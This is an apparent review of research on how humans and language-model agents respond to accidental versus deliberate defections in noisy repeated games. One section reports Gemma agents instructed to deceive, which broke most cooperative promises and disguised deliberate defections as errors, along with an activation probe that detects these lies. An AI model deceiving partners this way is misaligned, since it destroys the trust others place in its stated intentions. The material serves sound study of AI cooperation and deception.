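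When two copies of the intention-inferring agent played each other, cooperation collapsed between ε = 0.10 and ε = 0.15. The table shows what the agents had learned by round 500 about a partner's intentions after mutual cooperation, and what the Bayesian rule implies.

| ε | Learned p | p needed to forgive | Chance a defection was an accident | Rounds of mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
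| 0.05 | 0.954 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 80% |
| 0.10 | 0.907 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 60% |
| 0.15 | 0.761 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 25% |

The collapse starts when an accidental defection makes one agent suspect hostility and defect deliberately. The other agent correctly infers that this defection was intended, and retaliates. Each deliberate defection lowers the learned p, which makes the agents less likely to excuse the next accident. Tit-for-tat can't start this spiral of suspicion because it doesn't act on beliefs about its partner.

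The agents planned five rounds ahead, so they did not rely on a single move. At ε = 0.15 they could tolerate two defections in five rounds. A partner who always meant to cooperate would stay within that limit 97% of the time, and one who always meant to defect only 3% of the time, so the agents could still tell a consistently friendly partner from a consistently hostile one. The change was in how often the partner remained friendly. With p at 0.761, the chance of five cooperative intentions in a row is only about 25%.

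The noise level at which cooperation collapses depends on the agents' starting beliefs. At ε = 0.15, agents that initially expected their partner to reciprocate cooperated in 71% of rounds, compared with 26% for those with neutral beliefs and 14% for those that expected defection. Updating beliefs too quickly also reduced cooperation. In the tuning runs at ε = 0.10, agents that updated their beliefs about their partner every 50 rounds cooperated 74% of the time, while those that updated every five rounds cooperated only 17% of the time. Collapse is therefore a risk, but not inevitable, when two players infer each other's intentions at these noise levels.

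A readiness to cooperate was a disadvantage against win-stay lose-shift. That strategy alternates between cooperation and defection against a steady defector, who therefore earns 5 points and 1 point in alternate rounds, averaging 3, the same as mutual cooperation. Both agents learned to exploit this, but the intention model's expectation of cooperation delayed it, and the comparison agent scored slightly higher. With the payoffs of Rand and colleagues, the delay would lose more points, because alternating between 3 and 0 earns an average of 1.5 points a round, while mutual cooperation earns only 1.

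### Retaliation after a correct inference

An experimenter who flips a partner's move knows that the resulting defection was an accident, but the agent who receives it may have good reason to think it was deliberate. With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, the chance that an observed defection was an accident is 31%, so an agent that defects only when hostility is the more likely explanation will retaliate. It will be wrong in 31% of such cases even though its reasoning is sound, and in those cases its move will match a copier's.

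Even an agent that is certain its partner defected by accident can have a reason to defect. With Rand and colleagues' payoffs and hidden intentions, an agent that cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner gives up 1.5 points and gets back at most 1.48, whatever the partner meant. A contrite player retaliates because the partner lost good standing, without considering intent. So an agent that retaliates against an accident isn't necessarily copying its partner's moves, and one that forgives hasn't necessarily inferred the partner's intention, since generous tit-for-tat forgives by chance.

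A better test changes the probable cause of a defection while keeping the last round's realised moves the same. A copier will defect whether the stated noise level is 1% or 20%, and whether the partner has cooperated in nearly every earlier round or only half of them. An agent that infers intent should become more forgiving as either the noise level or the partner's record of cooperation rises. An agent that never becomes more forgiving may be a copier, or it may have started with such a low opinion of its partner that none of the changes brought p above 1 − ε. Showing the agent the partner's intended move removes this ambiguity because the agent no longer has to infer intent.

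## Human play when a partner's intended move is shown or hidden

People who can see what their partner meant to do cooperate about as much as people who play without errors. Most of them respond to the partner's intention, but in a repeated game a selfish player would do the same.

### The same game with intentions shown, hidden or never in doubt

Rand and colleagues compared three versions of their repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the explicit-intentions version, players saw both the move their partner intended and the move that was realised. In the hidden-intentions version, the computer made errors at the same rate (one move in eight), but players saw only the realised move. The third version had no errors.

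A player who cooperated always gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3 points in some sessions and 8 in others, for benefit-to-cost ratios of 1.5 and 4. Cooperation can be an equilibrium even when intentions are hidden, but only at the higher ratio.

The data cover 338 people at a Harvard laboratory, who knew the two options only as A and B. Of these, 128 took part in new sessions. The other 210, including everyone who played with their partner's intended move hidden, came from an experiment that *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) had reported. Each person played a series of matches with changing partners. The table shows how often they chose to cooperate in their last four matches, when they had some experience of the game.

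| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Intentions shown | No errors | Intentions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% | 49% | 32% |
| 4 | 75% | 78% | 59% |

Cooperation was 28 percentage points higher when intentions were shown than when they were hidden at the low ratio, and 16 points higher at the high ratio. Both differences were significant. Cooperation with intentions shown did not differ significantly from cooperation without errors, so errors seem to reduce cooperation mainly by hiding what people meant to do.

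The researchers did not assign people to these versions at random. They ran the hidden-intentions sessions earlier and used a stricter procedure to pair players in them, although a survey of almost 40,000 observations suggests that the procedure doesn't affect cooperation. Each version with shown intentions had only two sessions per ratio, so one unusually friendly group could have influenced the result.

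### Which of the two moves people answered

When an error made the partner's intended and realised moves differ, 82% of players' next decisions matched the intended move (84% at the low ratio and 80% at the high one). Players could have produced many of these matches without responding to intentions. Most intended moves were cooperative, so most errors were accidental defections, and a player who always cooperated would have matched the intended move in about 60% of these cases at the low ratio and 75% at the high one.

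Cooperation rates after each kind of move are better evidence. At the low ratio, the published regression implies that players cooperated 92% of the time after deliberate cooperation and 78% after accidental defection. Because 84% of decisions matched intentions overall, they must have cooperated less than 10% of the time after accidental cooperation. At the high ratio, they cooperated 36% of the time after accidental cooperation and, by the same reasoning, roughly 86% after accidental defection. A player who copied the partner's last move would cooperate more after accidental cooperation than after accidental defection, and an unconditional cooperator would cooperate equally after both.

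Outcomes still had some effect. At the low ratio, an accident lowered cooperation by 14 points when the partner had meant to cooperate. At the high ratio, players cooperated 36% of the time after a partner tried to defect and failed, compared with 28% after a successful attempt, but this difference was not significant.

### Estimating strategies from moves

Average rates can hide large differences between individuals, so Rand and colleagues also estimated how many people used each of several strategies.

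1. The researchers list candidate strategies. They began with 38 and kept the 17 that seemed to be in use in at least one version of the game.
2. For every decision a player made, they work out what each strategy would have done after the same history.
3. They assume that each player sticks to one strategy but occasionally slips, choosing the other move with probability e. (These slips are separate from the computer's errors.)
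4. They search for the strategy shares and the slip rate that make everyone's recorded decisions most probable.
5. They repeat the search on 100 resampled groups of players to see how much the estimated shares vary.

If a player made n decisions and strategy s predicts m of them, the probability of that player's record under s is

L(s) = (1 − e)^m × e^(n − m)

The search then maximises the sum, over all players, of

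ln[p(s₁)L(s₁) + p(s₂)L(s₂) + …]

where p(s) is the share of people using strategy s. Suppose a player made 32 decisions, and one strategy predicts 30 of them while another predicts 24. With a slip rate of 4%, each additional correct prediction makes the record 0.96/0.04 = 24 times as probable. Six additional predictions favour the first strategy by 24⁶, or about 190 million to one.

Fudenberg and colleagues tested the method on simulated players whose strategies they knew, and its estimates were close to the true shares. It can miss a strategy that fewer than about 5% of people use, and it can't find one that isn't on the list. It also has trouble separating strategies that rarely lead to different moves. In a group that nearly always cooperates, for example, a conditional cooperator looks much like an unconditional one.

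### Tolerant and punitive players

The next table gives the estimated shares when players could see intentions. "Grim" strategies cooperate until a defection and then defect for the rest of the match.

| Strategy | When it defects | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention-based tit-for-tat | After the partner meant to defect | 20% | 4% |
| Intention-based grim | For good, once either player has meant to defect | 26% | 14% |
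| Slower versions of these two | After two or three rounds of intended defection in a row | 9% | 34% |
| Tolerant tit-for-tat | After the partner both meant to defect and did so | 4% | 19% |
| Punitive two-tits-for-two-tats | For two rounds, after two rounds in a row with a bad intention or a bad result | 15% | 0% |
| Strategies based only on realised moves | Depends on the strategy | 4% | 13% |
| Always defect | Every round | 18% | 10% |
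| Always cooperate | Never | 2% | 7% |

When intentions were shown, ordinary tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, had an estimated share of zero at both ratios. When intentions were hidden, its share was 19% at the low ratio and 7% at the high one, and without errors it was 27% and 14%. Some people who appear to copy moves may therefore do so only because a move is the best information they have about intent.

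Rand and colleagues report that 77% of players at the low ratio and 69% at the high ratio disregarded outcomes. Those totals include players who always defected or always cooperated, and so disregarded intentions too. Players who responded only to intentions made up 55% at the low ratio and 52% at the high ratio.

The punitive strategy retaliates only after a second bad round, so a single accident doesn't trigger retaliation. But it retaliates as harshly after two accidents in a row as after two deliberate defections.

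Tolerance at the high ratio makes some sense, since restoring cooperation is worth a lot and an accidental kindness gives both players a chance to do so. Rand and colleagues offer two explanations for punitive play at the low ratio. Players who dislike being behind might retaliate to even the score, and at this ratio they lose less future cooperation by doing so. Or they might worry that a partner who has defected by accident will expect retaliation and defect again to pre-empt it. The data can't separate these explanations. The shares are also uncertain, with standard errors of 10 points for the tolerant strategy at the high ratio and 6 for the punitive one at the low ratio.

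The estimated share of strategies that use both intentions and outcomes rose between the first four matches and the last four, from 9% to 19% at the low ratio and from 4% to 19% at the high ratio, so people did not learn to ignore outcomes as they gained experience.

### Giving the benefit of the doubt

When intentions are hidden, players can allow for errors by being *lenient*, or continuing to cooperate after a partner's first defection. Fudenberg and colleagues studied leniency at four benefit-to-cost ratios with an error rate of 1/8. They measured it in matches where both players had cooperated until one of them defected.

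| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Chose to cooperate, all rounds | Cooperated after a first defection | Estimated share of lenient strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% | 29% | 18% |
| 2 | 49% | 63% | 62% |
| 2.5 | 61% | 67% | 60% |
| 4 | 59% | 66% | 63% |

Leniency jumps between ratios of 1.5 and 2, where cooperation also becomes possible in equilibrium. Many players said in a questionnaire that they gave a partner the benefit of the doubt after one defection and retaliated only after two or three. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that at a ratio of 4, the lenient strategy tit-for-two-tats would have earned 29.7 points a match against the estimated mix of players, compared with 24.0 for grim and 21.0 for always defecting. At a ratio of 1.5, always defecting would have earned the most.

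Leniency does not seem to be only a substitute for missing information, because it persisted when players could see intentions. At the high ratio, 66% of players overlooked a first defection when intentions were hidden, and 55% overlooked one they knew to be deliberate. Without errors, 42% overlooked a first defection. At the low ratio, leniency was about the same whether intentions were hidden (29%) or shown (28%).

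How far back people looked is clearer evidence that they were trying to infer intent. With intentions hidden, 43% of cooperative strategies at each ratio looked back no further than the previous round. With intentions shown, the share was 74% at the low ratio and 81% at the high one, almost the same as without errors. Players who can see intentions need only the last round to identify an error, which otherwise takes several rounds to distinguish from a pattern.

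The effect of the error rate is harder to interpret. At a ratio of 4, people were more lenient when the computer flipped one move in sixteen (77%) than when it flipped one in eight (66%), though the difference was only marginally significant. Fudenberg and colleagues found this surprising because, all else equal, a defection is less likely to be an accident when errors are rarer. But people also chose to cooperate more often at the lower error rate (82% of the time) than at the higher one (59%). Using those rates as a rough prior in Bayes' rule, the chance that a defection was an accident is 23% at the lower error rate and 17% at the higher one. Greater leniency at the lower rate could therefore be a reasonable response to more cooperative partners.

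### When players can only claim good intentions

Outside the laboratory, people usually learn about a partner's intentions from the partner, who may lie. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, tested whether players' claims about their intentions help. Their 312 participants in Nottingham played the hidden-intentions game with the same continuation chance and error rate, at ratios of 1.5 and 2. In half of the sessions, players chose to send either "I chose A" or "I chose B" with each move. The partner always saw the message unchanged, next to the realised move. Economists call such messages *cheap talk* because sending them doesn't affect the payoffs.

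| | Ratio 1.5, no messages | Ratio 1.5, messages | Ratio 2, no messages | Ratio 2, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to cooperate in first round | 39% | 28% | 47% | 60% |
| Chose to cooperate, all rounds | 25% | 21% | 33% | 44% |

Messages increased cooperation at the higher ratio. At the lower ratio they may have reduced it, but the fall was only marginally significant in the first round and not significant over all rounds.

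Most messages were true (68% at the lower ratio and 78% at the higher one), but 98% of participants at the lower ratio and 92% at the higher one sent at least one false message. Almost all the lies came from people who had chosen to defect but claimed to have cooperated. People who chose to defect admitted it about 60% of the time at both ratios, so a larger share of messages was true at the higher ratio only because more people chose to cooperate there.

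These lies made excuses unreliable. At the higher ratio, players chose cooperation and said so in 44% of decisions, and chose defection but claimed cooperation in about 21%. The computer changed one in eight of the honest choices to defection (5.5% of all decisions) and left seven in eight of the dishonest ones as defections (about 18%). About a quarter of excuses were therefore true; Arechar and colleagues report 24%, and 8% at the lower ratio. Without any message, the chance that a defection was an accident would have been about 10% at the higher ratio and 4% at the lower. An excuse roughly doubled that chance, but a lie was still much more likely.

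Players gave excuses some weight. At the higher ratio, when a partner had cooperated two rounds earlier and then defected, 52% of players cooperated after an excuse and 29% after an admission. At the lower ratio, the figures were 31% and 14%. A second excuse in a row helped little, and cooperation fell to 16% at the higher ratio and 7% at the lower. When message and realised move disagreed, 34% of decisions matched the message, far below the 82% that matched the intended move when the computer revealed it. The 34% and 82% come from different groups and partly different payoffs, and many of the Nottingham players defected whatever they saw, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much trust people lose when they can't verify an intention.

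Arechar and colleagues tentatively attribute the different effects of messages to whether honest players earned more. At a ratio of 2, cooperation can be an equilibrium even without messages, but it is risky because a cooperator loses heavily if the partner defects. Mostly honest messages reduce that risk. People who usually opened by cooperating and saying so earned 0.95 points a round, compared with 0.85 for everyone else. At a ratio of 1.5, simple cooperative strategies are not an equilibrium when intentions are hidden, so players have little reason to believe a claim of good intent. People who usually opened by defecting and claiming to have cooperated earned 0.43 points a round, compared with 0.24 for everyone else.

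### Why a selfish player responds to intentions

Because intentions help predict a partner's next move, even a selfish player can earn more by responding to them. Suppose your partner uses intention-based grim at the low ratio, and you can see each other's intentions. Allowing for errors, you earn an average of 0.875 points in a round if you both mean to cooperate, 2.375 if only you mean to defect, 0.125 if you both mean to defect, and −1.375 if only your partner means to defect. At any point, the match has an average of eight rounds left, counting the current one.

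- After an *accidental* defection, your partner still means to cooperate. Continuing to cooperate earns 8 × 0.875 = 7 points. Retaliating earns 2.375 points now and 0.125 in each of the seven remaining rounds, for a total of 3.25.
- After a *deliberate* defection, your partner will defect for the rest of the match. Cooperating in the next round would earn −1.375 points instead of 0.125.

A player who wants only points should therefore forgive an accidental defection and punish a deliberate one. Such a player would behave like an intention-based reciprocator without caring about the partner.

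Showing intentions also increases the return from cooperating. When intentions are hidden at the low ratio, cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner returns slightly less than the 1.5 points it gives up, because errors sometimes hide the good intention. When intentions are shown, a partner who responds to them always notices the good intention, so the return rises to 7/8 × 3/4 × 3 = 1.97 points. This can explain why people cooperated much more at the low ratio when they could see intentions.

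Rand and colleagues also calculated what each strategy would have earned per match against the players in their experiment.

| Strategy | Points, ratio 1.5 | Points, ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Intention-based tit-for-tat | 5.5 | 37.7 |
| Tolerant tit-for-tat | 5.3 | 37.5 |
| Punitive two-tits-for-two-tats | 5.2 | 36.5 |
| Ordinary tit-for-tat | 4.6 | 33.6 |
| Always defect | 4.1 | 19.1 |

Players who copied their partner's realised moves would have earned 16% less than with intention-based tit-for-tat at the low ratio and 11% less at the high ratio. Tolerant and punitive play reduced earnings much less, which may be why people didn't learn to give them up. Responding to outcomes can even be in a player's own interest if they expect their partner to do the same.

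This incentive may explain the contrast with the trembling-hand game, where no responder reacted to the choice of die alone. Players there had no future rounds to protect, so nothing offset their tendency to punish bad results. Repetition is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because luck had little effect on punishment in Charness and Levine's wage experiment, which also used one-shot games. How chance is presented may also matter, since people see a flipped move as less intentional than an unlucky lottery. Rand and colleagues describe a repeated prisoner's dilemma by Bereby-Meyer and Roth (2006) in which the partner's move selected a lottery over payoffs. Players responded to both the move and the lottery result, but more strongly to the move.

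### Fairness or self-interest

Matching a partner's intentions in a repeated game is therefore poor evidence that a player cares about fairness, and researchers need other ways to identify the motive.

In *Who cooperates in repeated games* (2014), Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand compared how people played the hidden-intentions game with how much they gave away in a dictator game, where giving can't earn anything back. People who gave more also cooperated more when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, but not when it could. Inequity aversion explained none of the common strategies better than the pursuit of money did. These results suggest that generosity matters mainly when cooperation doesn't pay. They don't directly settle why people respond to intentions they can see, because the participants never saw their partners' intended moves.

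Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014), in *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, reached a similar conclusion with a different repeated game, in which players could accept a loss to benefit the other player. Most of these sacrifices were consistent with players selfishly expecting future returns, though past kindness also had a subtler effect.

Experimenters can also hide a future game from players. Johnsen and Kvaløy (2014), in *Does Instrumental Reciprocity Crowd out Prosocial Behavior?*, had people play a trust game twice. Some knew from the start that they would meet the same partner again, while others learned of the second game only after the first. Only players who expected the second game could treat kindness in the first as an investment. The same design could test responses to accidents. A player who forgives an accidental defection but punishes a deliberate one, in what they believe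 is the final round, can't be doing it for future points, although they may be following a habit from repeated games.

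## Language-model agents when a defection may be an accident

Many studies measure how language models respond when a partner defects, but few vary the reason for the defection. Some recent studies add execution noise, let agents apologise, or have the experimenter make the partner defect. In these studies, many models do more than copy the last move. None of the studies compares how a model responds to accidental and deliberate defections when the realised moves are the same.

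### The reciprocity index

The usual measure of reciprocity is a model's cooperation rate after its partner cooperated minus its rate after its partner defected. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Felipe Affonso calls this difference the reciprocity index. The study covers 25 models from seven developers and pools ten games in which players can cooperate or not. The table gives the two rates for ten of the models, with the index in percentage points.

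| Model | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-move copier (by definition) | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 88.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 74.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 70.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | 7.7 |
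| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5% | 6.1% | 6.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −7.9 |

In these error-free games, an intention-based player could score as high as a copier, so the index combines the intention and outcome weights in a single number.

If the games had errors, the copier would score higher on the index than a player who responds only to intentions. Suppose a partner intends to cooperate in 80% of rounds whatever the player does, and the computer flips 10% of moves. The partner then intended to cooperate in 97% of the rounds where its realised move was cooperation and in 31% of those where it was defection. A player who sees the intended moves and responds only to them would cooperate at those two rates and score 67, while the copier would still score 100.

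Affonso calls cooperation after a defection "forgiveness" and describes the three Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders because they forgave less than 3% of the time. But a copier never cooperates right after a defection either, so that rate can't distinguish a grudge from copying. The models' lower rates of cooperation after a partner cooperated are better evidence of a grudge, since a player with a grudge keeps defecting when the partner returns to cooperation. Part of this shortfall, though, comes from knowing when the game would end. The prompt included the number of rounds, and Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the tenth and final round. Even a model that copied perfectly until then would cooperate after only eight of nine cooperative moves, or 89%.

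Nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, once each per game, while the smaller models also played each other. One of the fixed strategies moved at random, so its defections were unintentional, but the rates don't separate them from other defections.

Other benchmarks use similar measures. *CoopEval* (2026) reports how often each model takes each action after each of its co-player's possible previous actions, in four games. *SODE* (2026) measures how much an agent's cooperation drops after a partner exploits it, and treats a small drop as a failure to respond to exploitation. An agent that recognised an accident and overlooked it would also show a small drop.

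### GPT-4 and the partner who defected once

*Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, reports the best-known result about mistakes. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023, played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a program that defected only in round 1. Each player got 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 10 and the other player got 0. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine. When the researchers reordered and relabelled the options and described the payoffs as points, dollars or coins, joint cooperation stayed at or below 10% in all but two variations, both of which used coins.

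This refusal to forgive earned GPT-4 90 points, whereas copying the program's last move would have earned 74 and forgiving it immediately would have earned 72. GPT-4 also defected in every round when the researchers told it in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. The program never retaliated, so GPT-4 had a selfish reason to defect regardless of how it interpreted the first move.

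The researchers then told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, and it started cooperating again. The 2025 journal version does not give the round in which this happened. The 2023 preprint gives round 3, which implies that GPT-4 still defected in round 2.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program's move | D | C | C |
| GPT-4 with no mention of mistakes | C | D | D |
| GPT-4 after a warning about mistakes | C | D | C |
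| Last-move copier | C | D | C |
| Agent that excuses the defection immediately | C | C | C |

After the warning, GPT-4 made the same moves as a player that copies its partner's previous move. Round 2 was the only round that could have shown GPT-4 excusing the defection before its partner cooperated, and GPT-4 retaliated in that round.

The result doesn't prove that GPT-4 was copying either, because an agent that infers intent could make the same moves. Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that its partner always means to cooperate and a 20% chance that it always means to defect, and that either type makes the wrong move 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the first probability falls to 31% after the partner defects in round 1 and returns to 80% after the partner cooperates in round 2. The agent would then have good reason to defect in round 2 and cooperate in round 3.

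The experiment does show that GPT-4 was not following one fixed rule. It retaliated permanently without the sentence about mistakes but, it seems, for only one round with it. A player that only copied its partner's moves would have played the same way in both cases. GPT-4 may have taken the sentence as a reason to doubt that the defection was deliberate, or as a hint that it was supposed to forgive. The program never defected by accident, so the experiment could not compare GPT-4's responses to accidental and deliberate defections.

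### Gemma agents with real errors

Tirapongprasert and colleagues used actual execution noise, with a program flipping each chosen action with probability 0.1. Their agents ran on Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small Google model with public weights, and played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt gave a 70% chance of another round after each one, so the agents didn't know when the game would end.

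In some games, after choosing its action, each agent could send its partner one sentence, which the partner read before its next choice. Each agent also had a persona that its partner couldn't see. A neutral agent tried to maximise its own payoff, a benevolent one avoided deceiving or exploiting its partner, and a deceptive one had instructions to mislead. The researchers ran 15 games with messages and 15 without for each pairing of personas.

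The agents had little information for recognising an accident. The prompt gave a general warning about unintended actions but not the error rate, which Mahadew and Shock did supply to their formal agent. The prompt also described flipped moves, including the agent's own, as choices. An agent that had meant to cooperate could therefore read in the next round that it had chosen to defect, and the history gave it no record of the error for which it might apologise.

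Messages made neutral agents more willing to resume cooperation. After both players defected in a round, neutral agents cooperated 9% of the time without messages (95% interval 5% to 14%) and 22% of the time with them (18% to 27%). The researchers conclude that honest messages let a partner attribute the occasional defection to noise and forgive it.

Their data support part of this explanation. Neutral agents that promised to cooperate chose to defect only about 1% of the time. With a 10% error rate, about nine in ten defections after such a promise were therefore accidents, and a partner who believed the promise would have had good reason to forgive a defection.

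But the increase from 9% to 22% comes from rounds in which both agents had defected, and most of those defections were probably deliberate. The benevolent agents meant to cooperate in only 28% of rounds without messages and 33% with them, so only about 4% or 5% of their defections would have been accidents. The reported rates don't separate accidental from deliberate defections, so the agents may have forgiven more accidents, or they may have used the messages to agree on a fresh start after deliberate defections.

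One game the researchers describe fits the second explanation. Two neutral agents both defected in rounds 16 and 17. One of them wrote "I'm playing Defect this round" and added that it hoped they could both cooperate afterwards. Both cooperated in round 18. The researchers interpret the message as a sign that the recent defections were errors, but the agent presented its defection as a choice. To cooperate again, the other agent only had to believe the promise about the next round.

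In a game without messages, cooperation also broke down after one agent deliberately defected, in round 6, to "probe the opponent's strategy". The two agents then retaliated in different rounds, much like tit-for-tat players after a single error, and from about round 20 both defected until the end.

The researchers also compared the agents' intended moves with those of known computer strategies. Neutral agents without messages came closest to harsh variants of tit-for-tat, such as one that defects twice for each defection. With messages, they came closer to forgiving variants. Every prediction was based only on the moves actually played, so the comparison could not have identified an intention-based strategy even if an agent had used one.

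### Promises from deceptive agents

The deceptive agents broke 84% of their cooperative signals. The researchers also counted it as a lie when an agent passed off a deliberate defection as an error. These agents had instructions to deceive, so the 84% does not estimate how often the model would lie by default.

Deception changes how much an excuse is worth. Deceptive agents promised cooperation in 1,261 rounds, and in only 25 of those did they mean to cooperate and have the program turn the move into a defection. Among all the defections that followed their promises, only about one in forty was an accident. The same promise that made a neutral agent's defection look accidental was almost worthless from a deceptive agent, and the partner did not know which kind it was facing. (In the Nottingham experiment with people, about a quarter of excuses were true at the higher benefit-to-cost ratio.)

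Over time, though, the messages became evidence. The researchers measured how much a message revealed about the sender's next move in bits, where one bit is enough to identify which of two equally likely moves the sender will make. Messages from neutral and benevolent agents carried about half a bit, and those from deceptive agents 0.02 bits.

The success of false promises depended on the game. The researchers simulated a population in which personas that earned more points became more common. When agents could send messages in a prisoner's dilemma, benevolent agents took over in 70% of the simulations and deceptive agents died out, because players in that game can stop cooperating with one particular partner.

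In a four-player game, agents could either harvest apples or clean up the waste that reduced the harvest. Cleaners could not stop others from harvesting. A single deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 points a round with messaging and 3.76 without it. In 43% of the rounds in which deceptive agents harvested, they had promised to clean.

### Reading the intended move inside the agent

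Tirapongprasert and colleagues also tested whether the model's internal activity differs between deliberate and accidental defections. They recorded its *activations*, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next, when a deceptive agent stated its action, before the program could flip it. They then trained a classifier to distinguish broken promises in which the agent had meant to defect from those in which it had meant to cooperate but the program had reversed its move.

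The classifier scored 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used facts from the prompt, such as the round number and the players' records, scored 0.76, and one that used the text of the message scored 0.65. One that used the words of the agents' written private reasoning scored 0.50, so that reasoning did not help detect a planned lie.

The perfect score is based on only 25 accidents. The researchers split the games into five groups and tested the classifier on each in turn, so each test included about five accidents. When they shuffled the labels, the score fell to 0.39, which makes a flaw in the testing procedure less likely.

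A bigger limitation is the timing of the recording. The activations were recorded when the model was stating either "Cooperate" or "Defect", which was by definition its intended move. A classifier could therefore succeed by detecting which word the model was about to state, even if the activations contained no further information about deceit.

The result also concerns the agent that made the move, whereas intention-based reciprocity depends on the partner. The partner saw only the realised move and a message. A researcher can use the activations to identify which defections were accidents, but not to determine whether another agent would treat those defections differently.

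### Noise in newer models

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares simulated populations with and without noise, using twelve combinations of model and prompt. Each population began with equal numbers of three types of agent, including aggressive and cooperative ones. Noise made aggressive agents more likely to take over in all twelve combinations.

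The size of the effect varied widely. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and one style of prompt, cooperative agents took over in 47% of populations without noise and 28% with it. GPT-5.4 Mini had the largest shift, 28 percentage points. Claude 4.6, with the same style of prompt as GPT-5.4 Mini, shifted by only about one point.

Cooperation also declines with noise when both players copy their partner's last move, so the general pattern is what one would expect if the agents copied. But noise harms most other strategies too, including those that infer intent. The Claude agents' stability is equally hard to interpret, because generous tit-for-tat withstands noise fairly well by forgiving at random. Comparing overall results from noisy and error-free games can't show which defections an agent forgave.

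The study also shows that small samples can mislead. Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to become more cooperative under noise with 100 simulations per condition, but with 500, its cooperative outcomes fell by six points. Those of most other models also fell.

### What happens after an apology

Agents can apologise to show a partner that a defection was unintended, although people also apologise for things they did on purpose. Ufeoshi and colleagues tested apologies with four models: Mistral Large 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Both agents in each pair ran on the same model. The researchers specified how the first round had ended, so they could test every outcome equally often. The next table covers cases in which one agent had defected against a cooperator and then apologised.

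| Model | Defector cooperated next | Wronged agent cooperated next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |
| Last-move copier | 100% | 0% |

The wronged agents weren't copying, because a copier would have defected every time. Many forgave a defection that the prompt presented as deliberate. The prompt described which option each player "chose" and never mentioned errors. The list of reasons agents could pick for their apology included remorse, politeness and repairing trust, but not an accident. The experiment therefore measures forgiveness after a deliberate defection and gives no information about intention weight.

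The apology may not have caused the forgiveness. When a Claude agent defected and did not apologise, its partner cooperated 46% of the time, 30 percentage points less than after an apology. But the agents chose whether to apologise, so the researchers treat the difference as an association. The information in the prompt that led one Claude agent to apologise may also have led the other to cooperate. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised for nearly all their defections, which left too few cases without an apology for a comparison.

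In some situations, agents that apologised cooperated less. After mutual defection, Mistral agents cooperated 49% of the time if they had apologised and 94% of the time if they had not. Mistral's apologies as the injured party did not lead to cooperation either. In all 30 of those cases in the version without earlier history, both agents apologised and then defected.

The models differed in how much their apologies depended on who had caused the harm. When the prompt included one earlier round, GPT-5.5 was 95 percentage points more likely to apologise after its own lone defection than after its partner's. The difference was 97 points for Gemini and 14 for Claude, while Mistral was 11 points *less* likely to apologise after its own. GPT-5.5 and Gemini evidently distinguished between the player who caused the harm and the one who suffered it. Testing whether they also distinguished deliberate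 from accidental harm would require two cases in which the same player defected for different reasons.

A second experiment let an apologising agent take over some of its partner's penalty points. People tend to see an apology as more sincere when the person apologising gives something up. After a lone defection, apologies with compensation were followed by mutual cooperation when the agents ran on GPT-5.5 or Gemini, but not on Claude or Mistral. The agents again chose whether to compensate, so compensation may only have been a sign that an agent was already inclined to cooperate.

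### A defection inserted by the experimenter

An experimenter can also replace a partner's move without telling the agent. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) did this in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, using agents running on Google's Gemini Pro. In their game, two firms each choose how much to produce. Higher total output reduces the profit on each unit, so both firms earn more if both hold back. In this experiment, the firms earn the most together when each produces 3.75 units, while selfish play leads each to produce 5.

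After the two agents had each settled on an output of 3.75, the researchers raised one firm's output to 5.625 in round 6. That amount is the most profitable response to a partner producing 3.75, so it looked like a calculated betrayal. The other agent raised its output to 5. The researchers then cut the first firm's output to 2.5, well below the cooperative level, and the other agent returned to 3.75. They call this wordless cut an apology.

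The agent didn't match its partner's exact quantities, but it retaliated after a hostile move and cooperated after a generous one, as a player who copies the last move would in a game with only two options. Yao and colleagues describe the response as tit-for-tat. Nothing in the history suggested that someone else had changed the partner's move, so from the agent's point of view the partner had deliberately increased its output. An agent that responded to intentions would also have retaliated.

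The researchers present this as a single illustrative run, and the agents' instructions may have influenced it. The prompt they print for a related resource-sharing game instructs agents to match a low bid and punish a partner who exploits them. If an agent in the production game had similar advice, it could have retaliated and forgiven simply by following it.

### Agreements that agents break by mistake

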